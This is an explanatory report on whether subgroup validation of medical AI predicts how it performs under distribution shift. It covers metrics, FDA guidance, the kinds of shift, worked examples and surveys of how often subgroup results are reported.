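# Subgroup Validation of Medical AI and Whether It Predicts Failure Under Distribution Shift

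## What subgroup validation reports and what distribution shift is

Medical AI systems take in scans, electrocardiograms, skin photographs or health records and return a judgement, such as that a chest X-ray probably shows pneumonia. Before releasing a system, the manufacturer tests it on patients whose true condition doctors have already established and counts how often it is right. In subgroup validation, also called stratified validation, the manufacturer does this separately for different parts of the test data, such as women and men, young and old patients, or images from different brands of scanner. Each part is a subgroup, or stratum, and a subgroup table lists the score, sample size and margin of error for each. Hospitals, regulators and patients would like to use this table to predict who will fare badly when the system is used with new patients, equipment and users. Whether they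 can is an empirical question, and the answer depends on what exactly they want to predict.

Reporting accuracy by subgroup can reveal errors that overall accuracy hides. In a hypothetical example, a manufacturer tests a system on 1,000 patients. The system is right for 828 of the 900 patients in one group (92%) and 60 of the 100 in the other (60%). Its overall accuracy is 88.8%, close to its accuracy in the larger group, so someone who saw only that number would not suspect that the system is wrong for 40% of patients in the smaller group.

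*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, made this kind of breakdown prominent. It tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph and found far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. A year later, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document that accompanies a model and includes its scores by group.

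### The metrics

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the model gets right, is a crude measure. If 5% of patients have a disease, a model that clears everybody is 95% accurate but misses every patient who has it. Medical studies therefore distinguish sensitivity, the share of diseased patients whom the model flags, from specificity, the share of healthy patients whom it clears. Clinicians also want the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the disease. PPV depends on how common the disease is as well as on the model.

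Most models give each patient a score and flag those who score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A model can rank patients equally well within two groups, and so have the same AUROC in both, while giving everyone in one group lower scores. With a single threshold for all patients, it will then miss more of that group's disease, which a table of AUROCs alone would not reveal.

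A subgroup gap is the difference in a stated metric between two subgroups, or between the best- and worst-performing subgroups. The choice of metric matters because the model just described has no gap in AUROC but may have a large one in sensitivity.

Every score also needs a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in which patients were sampled. In the invented example, 60% of 100 patients gives a 95% interval of about 50% to 69%, while 92% of 900 gives about 90% to 94%. The intervals in the table allow only for chance in sampling patients from the same source, not for differences between that source and another hospital.

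### Four ways to divide the test data

Analysts can only form a subgroup from something that somebody wrote down, and the four common axes draw on different records.

Analysts usually get the anatomy, meaning the body part or region examined, from the header of the image file. DICOM, the standard format for medical images, has a field for the body part, and the hospital's examination code carries similar information. An analyst can use these to group wrist, hip and ankle films and score the model on each group. Technologists or scanner presets fill in the body part field, sometimes incorrectly.

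Demographic subgroups are defined by the date of birth, sex, race and ethnicity in the registration record. The analyst has to choose where to divide age into groups. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices, points out in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) that a hospital and a manufacturer may both have a field called "sex", with one recording sex at birth and the other self-reported sex. The same subgroup at two hospitals may therefore contain somewhat different people.

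The image header also gives the scanner's manufacturer, model and settings, and the file's origin identifies the site. The effects of scanner and site are hard to separate. If one hospital has only brand A scanners and another has only brand B, a difference in performance between brands may be due to differences between the hospitals' patients.

User skill describes the people who operate the system or interpret its output, so patient records don't contain it. Investigators determine it from job titles, years of practice or a questionnaire, and measure its effect in a reader study, in which clinicians interpret cases with and without the system's help. A test of the software alone has no users, so its results can't be broken down by user skill.

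### How a stratified validation proceeds

The FDA's draft guidance of 7 January 2025 sets out what manufacturers should include when they apply to market an AI-enabled device, and it covers each stage of the work.

The manufacturer first chooses subgroups that fit the intended use. The FDA would generally include sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site and the equipment that acquired the data, such as the brand of camera. Where applicable, it adds device configurations and conditions of use, with the user's skill level "when relevant". The list doesn't name body part, but it ends with other confounding factors, which could include it.

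The manufacturer should fix the analysis plan before seeing any results, because trying many splits afterwards is likely to turn up a difference by chance. With 20 independent subgroups and the usual 5% error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. The FDA therefore wants the plan to include a method for dealing with multiple comparisons.

The draft's advice on data collection comes closest to addressing how a model will perform at new hospitals. The test data should generally come from different sites than the development data. Researchers call such data external, and call data from the same source as the training set internal. The FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, because a model can learn incidental features of a dataset. If clinicians photographed melanomas with a ruler in the frame and harmless moles without one, the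 model may learn to detect rulers, and a test set with the same pattern will not reveal the mistake. Testing at three sites can expose a model that fails badly outside its development sites, but three scores give little information about how much performance varies across hundreds of hospitals.

The analyst then computes the scores and intervals. Treating several images from one patient as independent evidence makes the intervals too narrow. Quality filters can also inflate scores. The FDA describes two hypothetical skin-disease apps built on the same diagnostic model, one of which discards far more "low-quality" photographs. That app will score better because many of the discarded photographs were just hard to diagnose. The suggested remedy is to report how many cases the filter removed and to recalculate the scores as if the model had failed on all of them. In a subgroup table, a filter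 that removes more images from one group inflates that group's score in the same way.

Finally, the manufacturer writes the label. Under the draft, the label should give known limitations and performance across important subgroups. If users can change the operating threshold, it should give that performance for each threshold. Manufacturers currently rarely publish such results.

### Why the FDA wants subgroups, and how large they must be

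The FDA argues that good results in some groups can mask poor ones in others, as in the invented example. It adds that a device that performs poorly in a group may be unsafe for that group, and that the agency could then authorize the device for a narrower population. It considers AI especially prone to unexpected differences between groups because models pick up spurious patterns, particularly when data on different groups tend to come from different sites. Subgroup results on the label also give users practical information.

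The draft is more lenient about sample size. If a manufacturer makes a specific performance claim about a subgroup, the FDA expects a statistically significant result there and adequate statistical power, which is the chance that a study will detect a real difference. Otherwise, it asks only for an effort to include "reasonable numbers of patients".

One practical argument for this is the sample size required. To estimate a sensitivity of 85% to within five percentage points, a study needs roughly 200 diseased patients. If a fifth of patients have the disease and the subgroup makes up 0.3% of the population, the study would have to enrol more than 300,000 people to include that many from the subgroup, unless the manufacturer deliberately recruited from it.

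The FDA's own worked example illustrates this drawback. It describes a fictitious program that screens electrocardiograms for "Disease X" and an imaginary study of 25,000 patients from five health systems, 20% of whom have the disease. The FDA left placeholders for the confidence intervals. The last column below gives intervals calculated with Wilson's standard formula, assuming the disease is equally common in every group.

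| Group | Patients | With Disease X | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18,875 | 3,775 | 85.3% | 84–86% |
| Black or African American | 3,400 | 680 | 82.9% | 80–86% |
| Asian | 1,575 | 315 | 83.9% | 79–88% |
| Two or more races | 750 | 150 | 84.1% | 77–89% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 325 | 65 | 81.6% | 71–89% |
| Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander | 75 | 15 | 83.6% | 59–95% |

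American Indian and Alaska Native patients have the lowest score, but they may not be the group the program serves worst, because the true figure for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients could be 20 points lower than the printed one. Oddly, the model card in the same example includes a warning that the program's performance may not be fully characterized in people under 40, who number 2,500 in the study, but no such warning about the group with 75 patients. The example also breaks results down by age, recording device and hospital, but not by sex, and it gives no specificity for any subgroup.

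Analyzing finer combinations of subgroups does not solve this problem either, because each contains few patients. Two sexes, six age bands, six racial categories and four recording devices make 288 combinations, with an average of 87 patients in each, about 17 of whom have the disease.

The FDA treats the table only partly as a forecast. In its draft, it describes validation as evidence that a device performs "predictably and reliably in the target population", and asks manufacturers to test, as the risk warrants, how foreseeable changes in inputs and conditions of use affect the model's performance. But it also acknowledges that testing before release may not fully control the risks, because the environment can change afterwards, so it encourages manufacturers to monitor devices in use. In the Disease X example, each new site runs the program for a month on a subset of its patients, or supplies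 historical data, and software recalculates performance every six months.

### The status of the guidance

None of this is binding, because the document is a draft and even final FDA guidance only makes recommendations. The FDA's device centre listed finalizing the draft as a second-tier item in its work plan, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. The agency has since made it a top priority for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2 October 2026). The FDA does not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026.

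In a discussion paper dated 18 August 2026, the FDA raised the possibility of subgroup testing for medical devices that use generative AI, but did not require it. Generative AI systems produce text, images or other content and may hold open-ended conversations. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists subgroup performance as one of ten proposed benchmark elements, covering demographics, dialects, accents and literacy levels. The FDA's web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the document is not guidance and does not communicate expectations about evidence.

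The FDA also asks whether risk differs when generalists rather than specialists use a system, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's summary, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. One reason, according to a passage quoted in Eglovitch's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), is that the possible inputs and outputs may be too numerous for representative testing. If so, a subgroup table for a conversational system would cover a smaller share of actual use than a table for a program that reads one kind of scan.

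### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a manufacturer used to validate a model and the data the model receives in use. We can describe a shift by which probabilities have changed, writing *X* for the input (such as an image), *Y* for the patient's true condition and *G* for the subgroup.

In a mix shift, the proportions of the subgroups, P(*G*), change, but the distribution within each subgroup stays the same. Suppose the invented system from the start of this section moves to a hospital where the small group makes up 40% of patients instead of 10%. Its accuracy is still 92% in the large group and 60% in the small one, but its overall accuracy falls from 88.8% to 79.2%.

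In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and outcome, P(*Y* | *X*), stays the same. For example, a hospital might adopt a low-dose CT protocol that produces noisier images. A nodule with a given appearance is as likely to be cancer as before, but the model now receives many images unlike those it was trained on.

Outcome shift, also called concept drift, is a change in P(*Y* | *X*). The FDA's fictitious Disease X is defined as a heart wall at least 15 millimetres thick. If cardiologists lowered the cut-off to 13, some patients would go from healthy to diseased with the same electrocardiogram, and the unchanged model would miss many of them.

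Prevalence shift is a change in how common the disease is, P(*Y*). Statisticians call it label shift when diseased and healthy cases each look the same as before, so that P(*X* | *Y*) is constant. The Disease X program has a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 83%. At a prevalence of 20%, about 55% of the patients it flags have the disease. In a general clinic with a prevalence of 5%, only about 21% would if sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

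In practice, these shifts occur together. A new hospital may have older patients, a different scanner and less disease. Changes in users' behaviour and demographics can also alter the result of a human and a program working together, even when the program receives the same images. The FDA suggests monitoring these changes, among other things.

### Four forecasts that a table might support

People who say that a subgroup table "predicts" later failure may mean different things. They may expect a subgroup's score to stay about the same in use, or they may expect only that the worst subgroup will still be the worst. They may want to predict the size of the gap between subgroups, or to choose the model that will have the smallest gap in use. The invented figures below, which give accuracy in per cent for two models before release and at two new hospitals, show that one of these predictions can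 hold while another fails.

| Model and setting | Large group | Small group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, before release | 92 | 60 | 32 |
| Model A, North Hospital | 75 | 43 | 32 |
| Model A, South Hospital | 58 | 60 | 2, reversed |
| Model B, before release | 88 | 80 | 8 |
| Model B, North Hospital | 80 | 45 | 35 |

At North Hospital, Model A's table was right about the gap and about which group would do worse, and wrong about both scores by 17 points. At South Hospital the score for the small group carried over exactly, but it is now the better of the two, because performance in the large group collapsed. A buyer at North who chose Model B for its small gap would have been disappointed, although each model's table had correctly identified its own weaker group. (The buyer would still have done both groups of patients a small favour, since B is more accurate than A for each. The model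 with the smallest gap need not be the one that treats the worst-off group best.)

Different users need different forecasts of subgroup performance. A doctor with a patient over 80 needs a score for patients over 80, while a hospital deciding whose results to double-check can manage with a ranking. Studies also differ in which forecast they support. If a study trains a hundred models and finds that those with small subgroup gaps in the original setting also have small gaps in new settings, that is good evidence for choosing among models, but the doctor still doesn't know what sensitivity to expect.

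## Theory: when a subgroup's score carries over to a new setting

Under a mix shift, every subgroup's score stays the same apart from chance, so a doctor can rely on the subgroup table. Other shifts can change the scores, the ranking and the gap.

### When only the mix changes

The loss is the penalty for the model's answer on one patient. For accuracy, it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the error rate. The average over a whole hospital is the average within each subgroup, weighted by that subgroup's share of patients. In a mix shift only the shares change, so

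overall loss in use = Σ *q*(*g*) × *L*(*g*)

Here *q*(*g*) is the share of the new hospital's patients who are in subgroup *g*, *L*(*g*) is the loss for that subgroup in the subgroup table, and Σ means the sum over all subgroups. The hospital can count the shares from its registration records, without new diagnoses. Each patient has to belong to exactly one subgroup. A table with one row for women and another for people over 60 does not fit the formula, because women over 60 would count twice.

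Machine-learning researchers often call this subpopulation shift. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) shows that its effect depends on how much the subgroups' shares change, how much their losses differ, and whether the subgroups that grow have higher losses. If every subgroup has the same loss, changing the mix has no effect. With two subgroups, the effect is the change in share times the gap between them. In the invented system from the previous section, the smaller group grew from 10% to 40% of patients and the gap was 32 points, so accuracy fell by 0.30 × 32 = 9.6 points.

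The gap between subgroups also stays the same if no subgroup's own distribution of inputs and outcomes changes. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* for a broad class of fairness measures that ignore group size. A pure mix shift therefore preserves what people might want to forecast from the table: each subgroup's score, the ranking, the gap, and which model has the smallest gap.

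Overall sensitivity weights each subgroup by its share of the diseased patients, not of all patients, because sensitivity is measured only in people with the disease. Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of younger and older patients, and the model's sensitivity is 0.90 in the younger group and 0.70 in the older. If 5% of the younger patients and 20% of the older ones have the disease, older patients make up 80% of the diseased, and overall sensitivity is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.74. A simple average would give 0.80. For specificity, the weights are each subgroup's share of the healthy patients, and for positive predictive value (PPV), its share of the flagged patients.

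### Why pooled AUROC is not an average of subgroup AUROCs

Error is defined for a single patient, but AUROC compares pairs of patients, one diseased and one healthy. In the pooled population, many of these pairs contain patients from different subgroups, and AUROCs computed within each subgroup leave those pairs out.

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, introduced a measure for such pairs, the xAUC. It is the probability that the model scores a random diseased patient from one group above a random healthy patient from another. For two groups, the overall figure is then a sum of four terms, which *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) sets out for clinical models:

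overall AUROC = *d*₁*h*₁ AUC₁ + *d*₂*h*₂ AUC₂ + *d*₁*h*₂ xAUC₁₂ + *d*₂*h*₁ xAUC₂₁

The *d*'s are the two groups' shares of the diseased patients, and the *h*'s are their shares of the healthy ones. AUC₁ and AUC₂ are the figures in an ordinary subgroup table. xAUC₁₂ compares diseased patients in group 1 with healthy patients in group 2, and xAUC₂₁ is the same comparison with the groups swapped.

The cross-group terms can matter a lot. Suppose a chest X-ray model gives healthy patients a score of 4 and diseased patients a score of 5 if they stood for the X-ray, but 8 and 9 if a technician X-rayed them in bed. It ranks patients perfectly within each group, so both subgroup AUROCs are 1.00, but every healthy bedside patient scores higher than every diseased standing patient. If half the patients in each group have the disease, the pooled AUROC is 0.91 when 90% of patients stand and 0.75 when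 50% do, even though any weighted average of the subgroup AUROCs would be 1.00.

This example adapts a construction from *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026), which used it to show that choosing between models this way can go wrong. If we add a third group, to which the model gives even higher scores, we can compare the model with a second one whose AUROC is about 0.71 in any mix of the groups. The first model has the higher AUROC within every group and in every mixture of two groups, but in an equal mixture of all three its AUROC is 0.67, lower than the second model's.

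Movahhedrad and colleagues measured how often this happens with scores that predict when another AI system is wrong. On a language model's answers to four kinds of question, one score beat another on every kind in 239 comparisons, and 66 of these reversed under some mixture of the kinds. On artificially degraded photographs in four categories, none of 15 such comparisons reversed. Neither dataset is medical, so these rates are weak evidence about hospital models.

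They also proved that reversals of this kind cannot occur if each model's scores have the same distribution in every group. Developers can meet this condition by converting scores to ranks within each group, which removed all 66 reversals. In medicine, this fix could do more harm than the reversals. If older patients have more disease, a good model should give them higher scores on average, and ranking each age group separately removes that difference.

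Some medical evidence suggests that the cross-group pairs matter. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested PREVENT, an equation that predicts ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, on the records of 166,088 US patients. The AUROC within each racial group was nearly the same: 0.772 for Black patients, 0.773 for White patients and 0.785 for Asian patients. When they counted every pair with at least one member from the group, the figures became 0.790, 0.789 and 0.710. However, a related measure that also uses the timing of events was highest for Asian patients, at 0.840 against about 0.77 for the other two groups. It's therefore unclear which group's patients the equation ranks least accurately, but both measures showed differences that the within-group figures did not.

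### When prevalence changes

The Disease X example showed that PPV falls when a disease becomes rarer. To see why, take a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 in a subgroup where 20% of patients have the disease. Among 1,000 of them, the model flags 180 of the 200 diseased patients and 80 of the 800 healthy ones. Its PPV is 180/260, or 69%. At a hospital where 2% have the disease, it flags 18 of 20 diseased patients and 98 of 980 healthy ones, so its PPV is 18/116, or about 16%. In general,

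PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

A subgroup's PPV therefore carries over only to places where the disease is just as common in that subgroup. The ranking of subgroups by PPV can also change. If prevalence is 20% in women and 2% in men, this model has a PPV of 69% in women and 16% in men, although it detects disease equally well in both. At a hospital where the prevalences are reversed, men would have the higher PPV. If a manufacturer publishes sensitivity and specificity for each subgroup, each hospital can calculate the PPV from its own prevalence.

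This works only if diseased patients look the same in the new setting as in the old one, and healthy patients do too. A screening clinic, for example, has a lower prevalence than a referral hospital, but its diseased patients are also likely to be at an earlier stage and harder to detect. Sensitivity would then fall along with prevalence, and the formula would still be too optimistic if it used the old sensitivity.

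### When the patients inside a subgroup change

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, split the change in a subgroup's loss into a part due to covariate shift and a part due to outcome shift. Setting 0 is the validation setting, and setting 1 is the new hospital. For each patient, the model predicts the outcome *Y* from the inputs *X*, with loss ℓ. The inputs also define the subgroup *A*. The subgroup's average loss is E₀[ℓ | *A*] in the validation data, which is the number in the table, and E₁[ℓ | *A*] at the new hospital.

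The remaining symbol, *Z*<sub>d</sub>(*x*), is the expected loss for patients with input *x* in setting *d*, where *d* is 0 or 1. The loss is an expectation because patients with indistinguishable images may have different diagnoses. If the model clears every patient whose image shows a certain faint shadow, and 30% of them have pneumonia in the validation data, then *Z*₀(*x*) is 0.30 for that image.

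The decomposition is

E₁[ℓ | *A*] − E₀[ℓ | *A*] = E₁[*Z*₁ − *Z*₀ | *A*] + (E₁[*Z*₀ | *A*] − E₀[*Z*₀ | *A*])

The average loss in each setting is the average of *Z* over the inputs there, so the left side equals E₁[*Z*₁ | *A*] − E₀[*Z*₀ | *A*]. Subtracting and adding E₁[*Z*₀ | *A*] gives the right side. E₁[*Z*₀ | *A*] is the average loss the model would have on the new hospital's inputs if inputs and outcomes were related as they were during validation. The part in brackets is the covariate shift. The remaining term, E₁[*Z*₁ − *Z*₀ | *A*], is the outcome shift, the effect of the change in that relationship on the new hospital's patients.

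Suppose 80% of the women in the validation data have clear images, on which the model errs 5% of the time, and 20% have the faint shadow, on which it errs 30% of the time. Its error rate for women is 10%. At the new hospital, half the women have the faint shadow, which by itself would raise the error rate to 17.5%. The new hospital also confirms diagnoses with CT, which finds pneumonia in 45% of the women with the shadow rather than 30%. This raises the model's error rate on those women to 45% and its error rate for all women to 25%. Covariate shift and outcome shift each account for 7.5 points of the 15-point increase.

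The split depends partly on whether the inputs or the outcomes are changed first. Singh and colleagues change the inputs first. In the reverse order, the total in the same example is still 15 points, but 3 are outcome shift and 12 are covariate shift, because fewer women had the shadow in the validation data.

### An example in which the score, the ranking and the gap all change

Covariate shift can invalidate the results in a subgroup table even if the model and the relationship between images and diagnoses stay the same. In this invented example, a model detects pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its sensitivity for men is the same whether they are X-rayed standing or lying in bed, but its sensitivity for women is much lower when they are lying in bed. The two right-hand columns give overall sensitivity when 80% or 30% of the diseased patients of each sex are X-rayed standing.

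| | Standing | Bedside | 80% standing (validation) | 30% standing (new hospital) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Men | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Women minus men | +0.08 | −0.22 | +0.02 | −0.13 |

Before release, the table would have only the rows for women and men and the column for 80% standing. A reader would conclude that the model works slightly better for women. At the new hospital, where many patients are too ill to stand, it misses 31% of diseased women and 18% of diseased men. If a miss counts as a loss of 1, the loss among diseased women has risen from 0.16 to 0.31, and all of the increase comes from covariate shift. The model misses a smaller share of diseased women than of diseased men only where more than about 73% of diseased women stand.

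Now suppose a competing model has a sensitivity of 0.80 for women and 0.84 for men in both positions. A buyer looking for the smallest gap would choose the first model, because its gap is 2 points and the competitor's is 4. At the new hospital, the first model's gap is 13 points and the competitor's is still 4.

If the table had had separate rows for standing women, bedside women, standing men and bedside men, an analyst who knew the new hospital's share of standing patients could have forecast all of this. The same event is a covariate shift within two large subgroups or a mix shift among four small ones, depending on how the analyst divides the data. This is the best theoretical argument for detailed tables, but finer subgroups contain fewer patients, as the previous section showed.

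Singh and colleagues took a model that predicts unplanned readmission, trained on 27 variables at an academic hospital, and applied it at a safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients. Average accuracy fell by 6.1%, but in one subgroup, with 41.8% of the new hospital's patients, it fell by 15.4%. Using SHIFT, a statistical test built on the decomposition, they traced the drop mainly to the number of emergency department visits, which the two hospitals had extracted differently from their records. After they corrected the extraction, covariate shift no longer caused a statistically significant drop in any subgroup. A subgroup table from the academic hospital could not have predicted this, because the problem was in how the second hospital prepared its data.

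### What a difference between subgroups means

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that subgroup scores are easy to misread even as descriptions of the validation data, before asking whether they carry over to a new setting. ("Disaggregated evaluation" means reporting scores by subgroup.) Even the best possible model will usually have gaps between groups, but people tend to treat a gap as a sign that the model is worse for one group than it should be.

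Even a model that knows each patient's exact risk given the available inputs can perform worse in one group than in another. For example, suppose every younger patient has a risk of either 2% or 98%, while half the older patients have a risk of 2% and half a risk of 40%. If the model flags anyone above 50%, it is wrong for 2% of the younger patients and 21% of the older ones. The older patients are harder to classify, and no other model with the same inputs could have a lower error rate in either group. Pfohl and colleagues worked through several ways in which groups can differ, including different inputs, different prevalence and different relations between inputs and outcomes. Optimal prediction did not guarantee equal performance in any of them. Equal scores are not reassuring either, since a poor model for an easy group can have the same score as an excellent model for a hard one.

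Whether a subgroup gap carries over to a new setting depends partly on its cause. If a model performs worse on older patients only because more of them have ambiguous images, the gap should shrink at a hospital where their images are clearer. If the model has learned the wrong relation between image and diagnosis for older patients, clearer images may not help.

The concern is greater when the data leave some people out. Pfohl and colleagues simulated a dataset that includes 80% of the people without the outcome in both groups, but only 50% of those with it in one group and 25% in the other. If 20% of each group really had the outcome, the prevalences in the data would be about 13.5% and 7.2%. A model that fitted these data perfectly would underestimate risk in both groups, and more so in the second. Test data selected in the same way would not reveal the error, because the predicted risks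 would match the recorded outcomes.

Selection distorts some metrics more than others. In this simulation, selection depends only on group and outcome, so the diseased people in the data are typical of the diseased people in their group, and sensitivity at a given threshold would be correct. If the data had included only severe cases, which are usually easier to detect, sensitivity would be misleading. A reader of the table therefore needs to know how patients got into the test data, which they can't learn from the test data alone.

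Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, give three medical examples of biased data that call for different remedies:

- Doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound later than in another, so the disease looks different in the two regions.
- Unequal access to healthcare makes a disease more common in one racial group.
- A language model extracts diagnoses from radiology reports, and makes more mistakes with reports in some languages.

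The third is especially awkward for a subgroup table because the analyst would be scoring the model against wrong labels. Jones and Glocker tested the effect of such errors on training by relabelling 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy, then testing the models on correct labels. Accuracy fell significantly only where a computer could easily identify the group from the image, as with sex on chest X-rays (an AUROC of about 0.98). Where the group was hard to identify, as with sex on retinal photographs (0.64), the model had to treat both groups alike and mostly learned the correct rule from the other group's labels. If the test labels had contained the same errors, the damaged models could have looked accurate in the table.

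They conclude that every measure of bias depends on assumptions about what caused the patterns in the data, because opposing causal explanations can fit the same dataset equally well. In 2022, Schrouff and colleagues used this kind of causal reasoning to diagnose real transfers between medical settings.

### The proposed remedy and its limits

Pfohl and colleagues don't want to abolish subgroup tables. They recommend adding a controlled evaluation, which asks whether a known difference between a subgroup and the whole population explains the gap. It works as follows:

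1. The analyst chooses a control variable *V*, using knowledge of how the data arose. It might be the inputs, the true outcome or the model's own risk score.
2. For each patient in the test data, the analyst estimates the probability of belonging to the subgroup given *V*, and uses this as the patient's weight. The weighted population then has the same distribution of *V* as the subgroup.
3. The analyst computes the model's score on the weighted population and subtracts it from the subgroup's actual score.

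If the result is close to zero, *V* explains the gap. Suppose another X-ray model has a sensitivity of 0.90 on standing images and 0.60 on bedside ones, for both sexes. If 30% of diseased women and 80% of diseased men are imaged standing, its sensitivity is 0.69 for women and 0.84 for men. Weighting the whole diseased population to match the women's mix of positions also gives a sensitivity of 0.69, so position explains the entire gap.

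Which variable to control for depends on why the groups' scores differ. For a model that doesn't use group membership, controlling for the inputs works if the same inputs imply the same risk in every group. Controlling for the true outcome works if the groups differ only in prevalence. In other cases neither is generally enough, and controlling for the risk score works only if the model is already optimal for each group. The experiments used simulated data and US census data, with none from a medical AI system, and the results generally agreed with the theory. In the census data, the inputs explained differences between racial and ethnic groups better when the model predicted income than when it predicted public health insurance.

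The method can pass a bad model, a serious weakness that Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. If a model handles bedside images poorly because its training data included few of them, controlling for position will "explain" the women's low sensitivity, although a better model could have avoided it. Missed pneumonia still harms these women, even when position explains the gap.

Weighting can also fail with medical images. If a chest X-ray reveals a patient's sex almost perfectly, weighting the population to match women's images selects the women, so the analyst compares women with themselves and finds no difference, regardless of how the model performs. Controlling for a few recorded features, such as position or severity, avoids this problem but accounts only for those features.

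Analysts can also use weighting to forecast a subgroup's score at a new hospital, by weighting the subgroup's validation patients to resemble that subgroup's patients there. This extends the mix formula to inputs that don't fall into categories. It still requires that inputs have the same relationship to the outcome in both places, and that the validation data include every kind of patient the new hospital has. If the validation data contain no bedside images, for example, weighting can't make up for their absence.

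### The conditions for a forecast

A reader who expects a subgroup's score to carry over unchanged is making many assumptions. Some can be tested before release, others only when a particular hospital is about to adopt the system.

| Condition | How to check it | Can the manufacturer check it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| The subgroup has enough diseased and healthy patients | Confidence intervals | Yes |
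| The reference diagnoses are correct, and selection did not distort the subgroup | Experts re-read a sample; analysts trace who is missing and why | Partly |
| The new hospital uses the same software, threshold and data preparation | Inspection at installation | No, but the hospital can before first use |
| The subgroup has the same mix of inputs, or the model does equally well on all of them | Compare inputs from both places; test the model on finer subgroups | Partly: it can test finer subgroups, but needs the hospital's data to compare inputs |
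| The same inputs imply the same risk | Confirmed diagnoses from the new hospital | Only for hospitals that supply them |
| For PPV, the disease is equally common in the subgroup | Local prevalence | Only for hospitals that supply it |

Ranking subgroups requires less than predicting their scores, as Model A's results at North Hospital illustrated. If no subgroup's true score moves by more than *m* points, two subgroups keep their order whenever the true gap between them exceeds 2*m*. A 32-point gap would therefore preserve the order if each score changed by less than 16 points, but the 2-point advantage for women in the X-ray example could disappear if each score moved by one point. Chen and colleagues derived more elaborate bounds on the same principle, which limit growth in the disparity to a certain rate times the size of the shift. Using these bounds still requires an estimate of how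 large the shift could be, which the subgroup table doesn't contain.

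## Surveys of published subgroup results: what is reported and how precisely

Every forecast discussed so far depends on a table of reliable subgroup results. For most medical AI products, no such table is public. Many of the tables that are public include so few patients that repeating the test at the same hospital could change how the subgroups rank.

### How often subgroup results reach print

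Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, collected 545 studies that tested commercial radiology products on patients from outside the training data. Of these, 392 reported how many patients of each sex, age group or race they had tested, but only 83 reported the product's performance for any of these groups. Of those 83, 77 also gave the number of patients in the groups they scored, and these 77 studies cover 52 of the 252 products surveyed.

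Newer studies were not significantly more likely to include subgroup results. Manufacturer-funded studies were about as likely to include them as other studies, although the interval for that comparison runs from half the odds to almost double.

Researchers who study US devices usually read instead the summary that the FDA publishes when it clears a device. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, reviewed the summaries of 691 devices from 1995 to July 2023 and found that 60 reported performance by subgroup. The share rose from 2.5% before 2021 to 19.3% from 2021 onwards.

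Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reported higher figures for the 903 devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. A clinical study was available for 505 of them, and 28.7% of those studies gave information on sex subgroups and 23.2% on age subgroups. The paper did not clearly distinguish performance by sex from a count of men and women, which may explain much of the difference.

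Such counts are far more common than subgroup results. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025), 43.5% of the summaries for 168 devices authorized in 2024 gave the sex of the people tested, and 15.5% gave their race or ethnicity. *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* (2026) reports figures of 58.6% and 35.8% for AI studies in leading eye journals from 2020 to 2023. A hospital can learn from these counts whether a manufacturer tested its product on people like the hospital's patients, but not how well the product performed on them.

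Japanese law requires every medical device to come with a leaflet called a package insert. Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, read the inserts of the 20 AI radiology products that the national regulator, the PMDA, had approved by the end of 2024. None gave performance by age, sex, ethnicity or hospital, and three gave it by scanner vendor. The inserts reported results by user skill much more often. Twelve products had a study in which clinicians used the software, and the inserts for 11 of them gave results by the clinicians' specialty or experience.

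| Survey | Documents | Number | With performance by subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walston and colleagues | Studies of commercial radiology AI | 545 studies | 83 (15%): age 67, sex 62, race or ethnicity 9 |
| Lin and colleagues | FDA summaries | 691 devices | 60 (9%): sex 49, age 37, race or ethnicity 17 |
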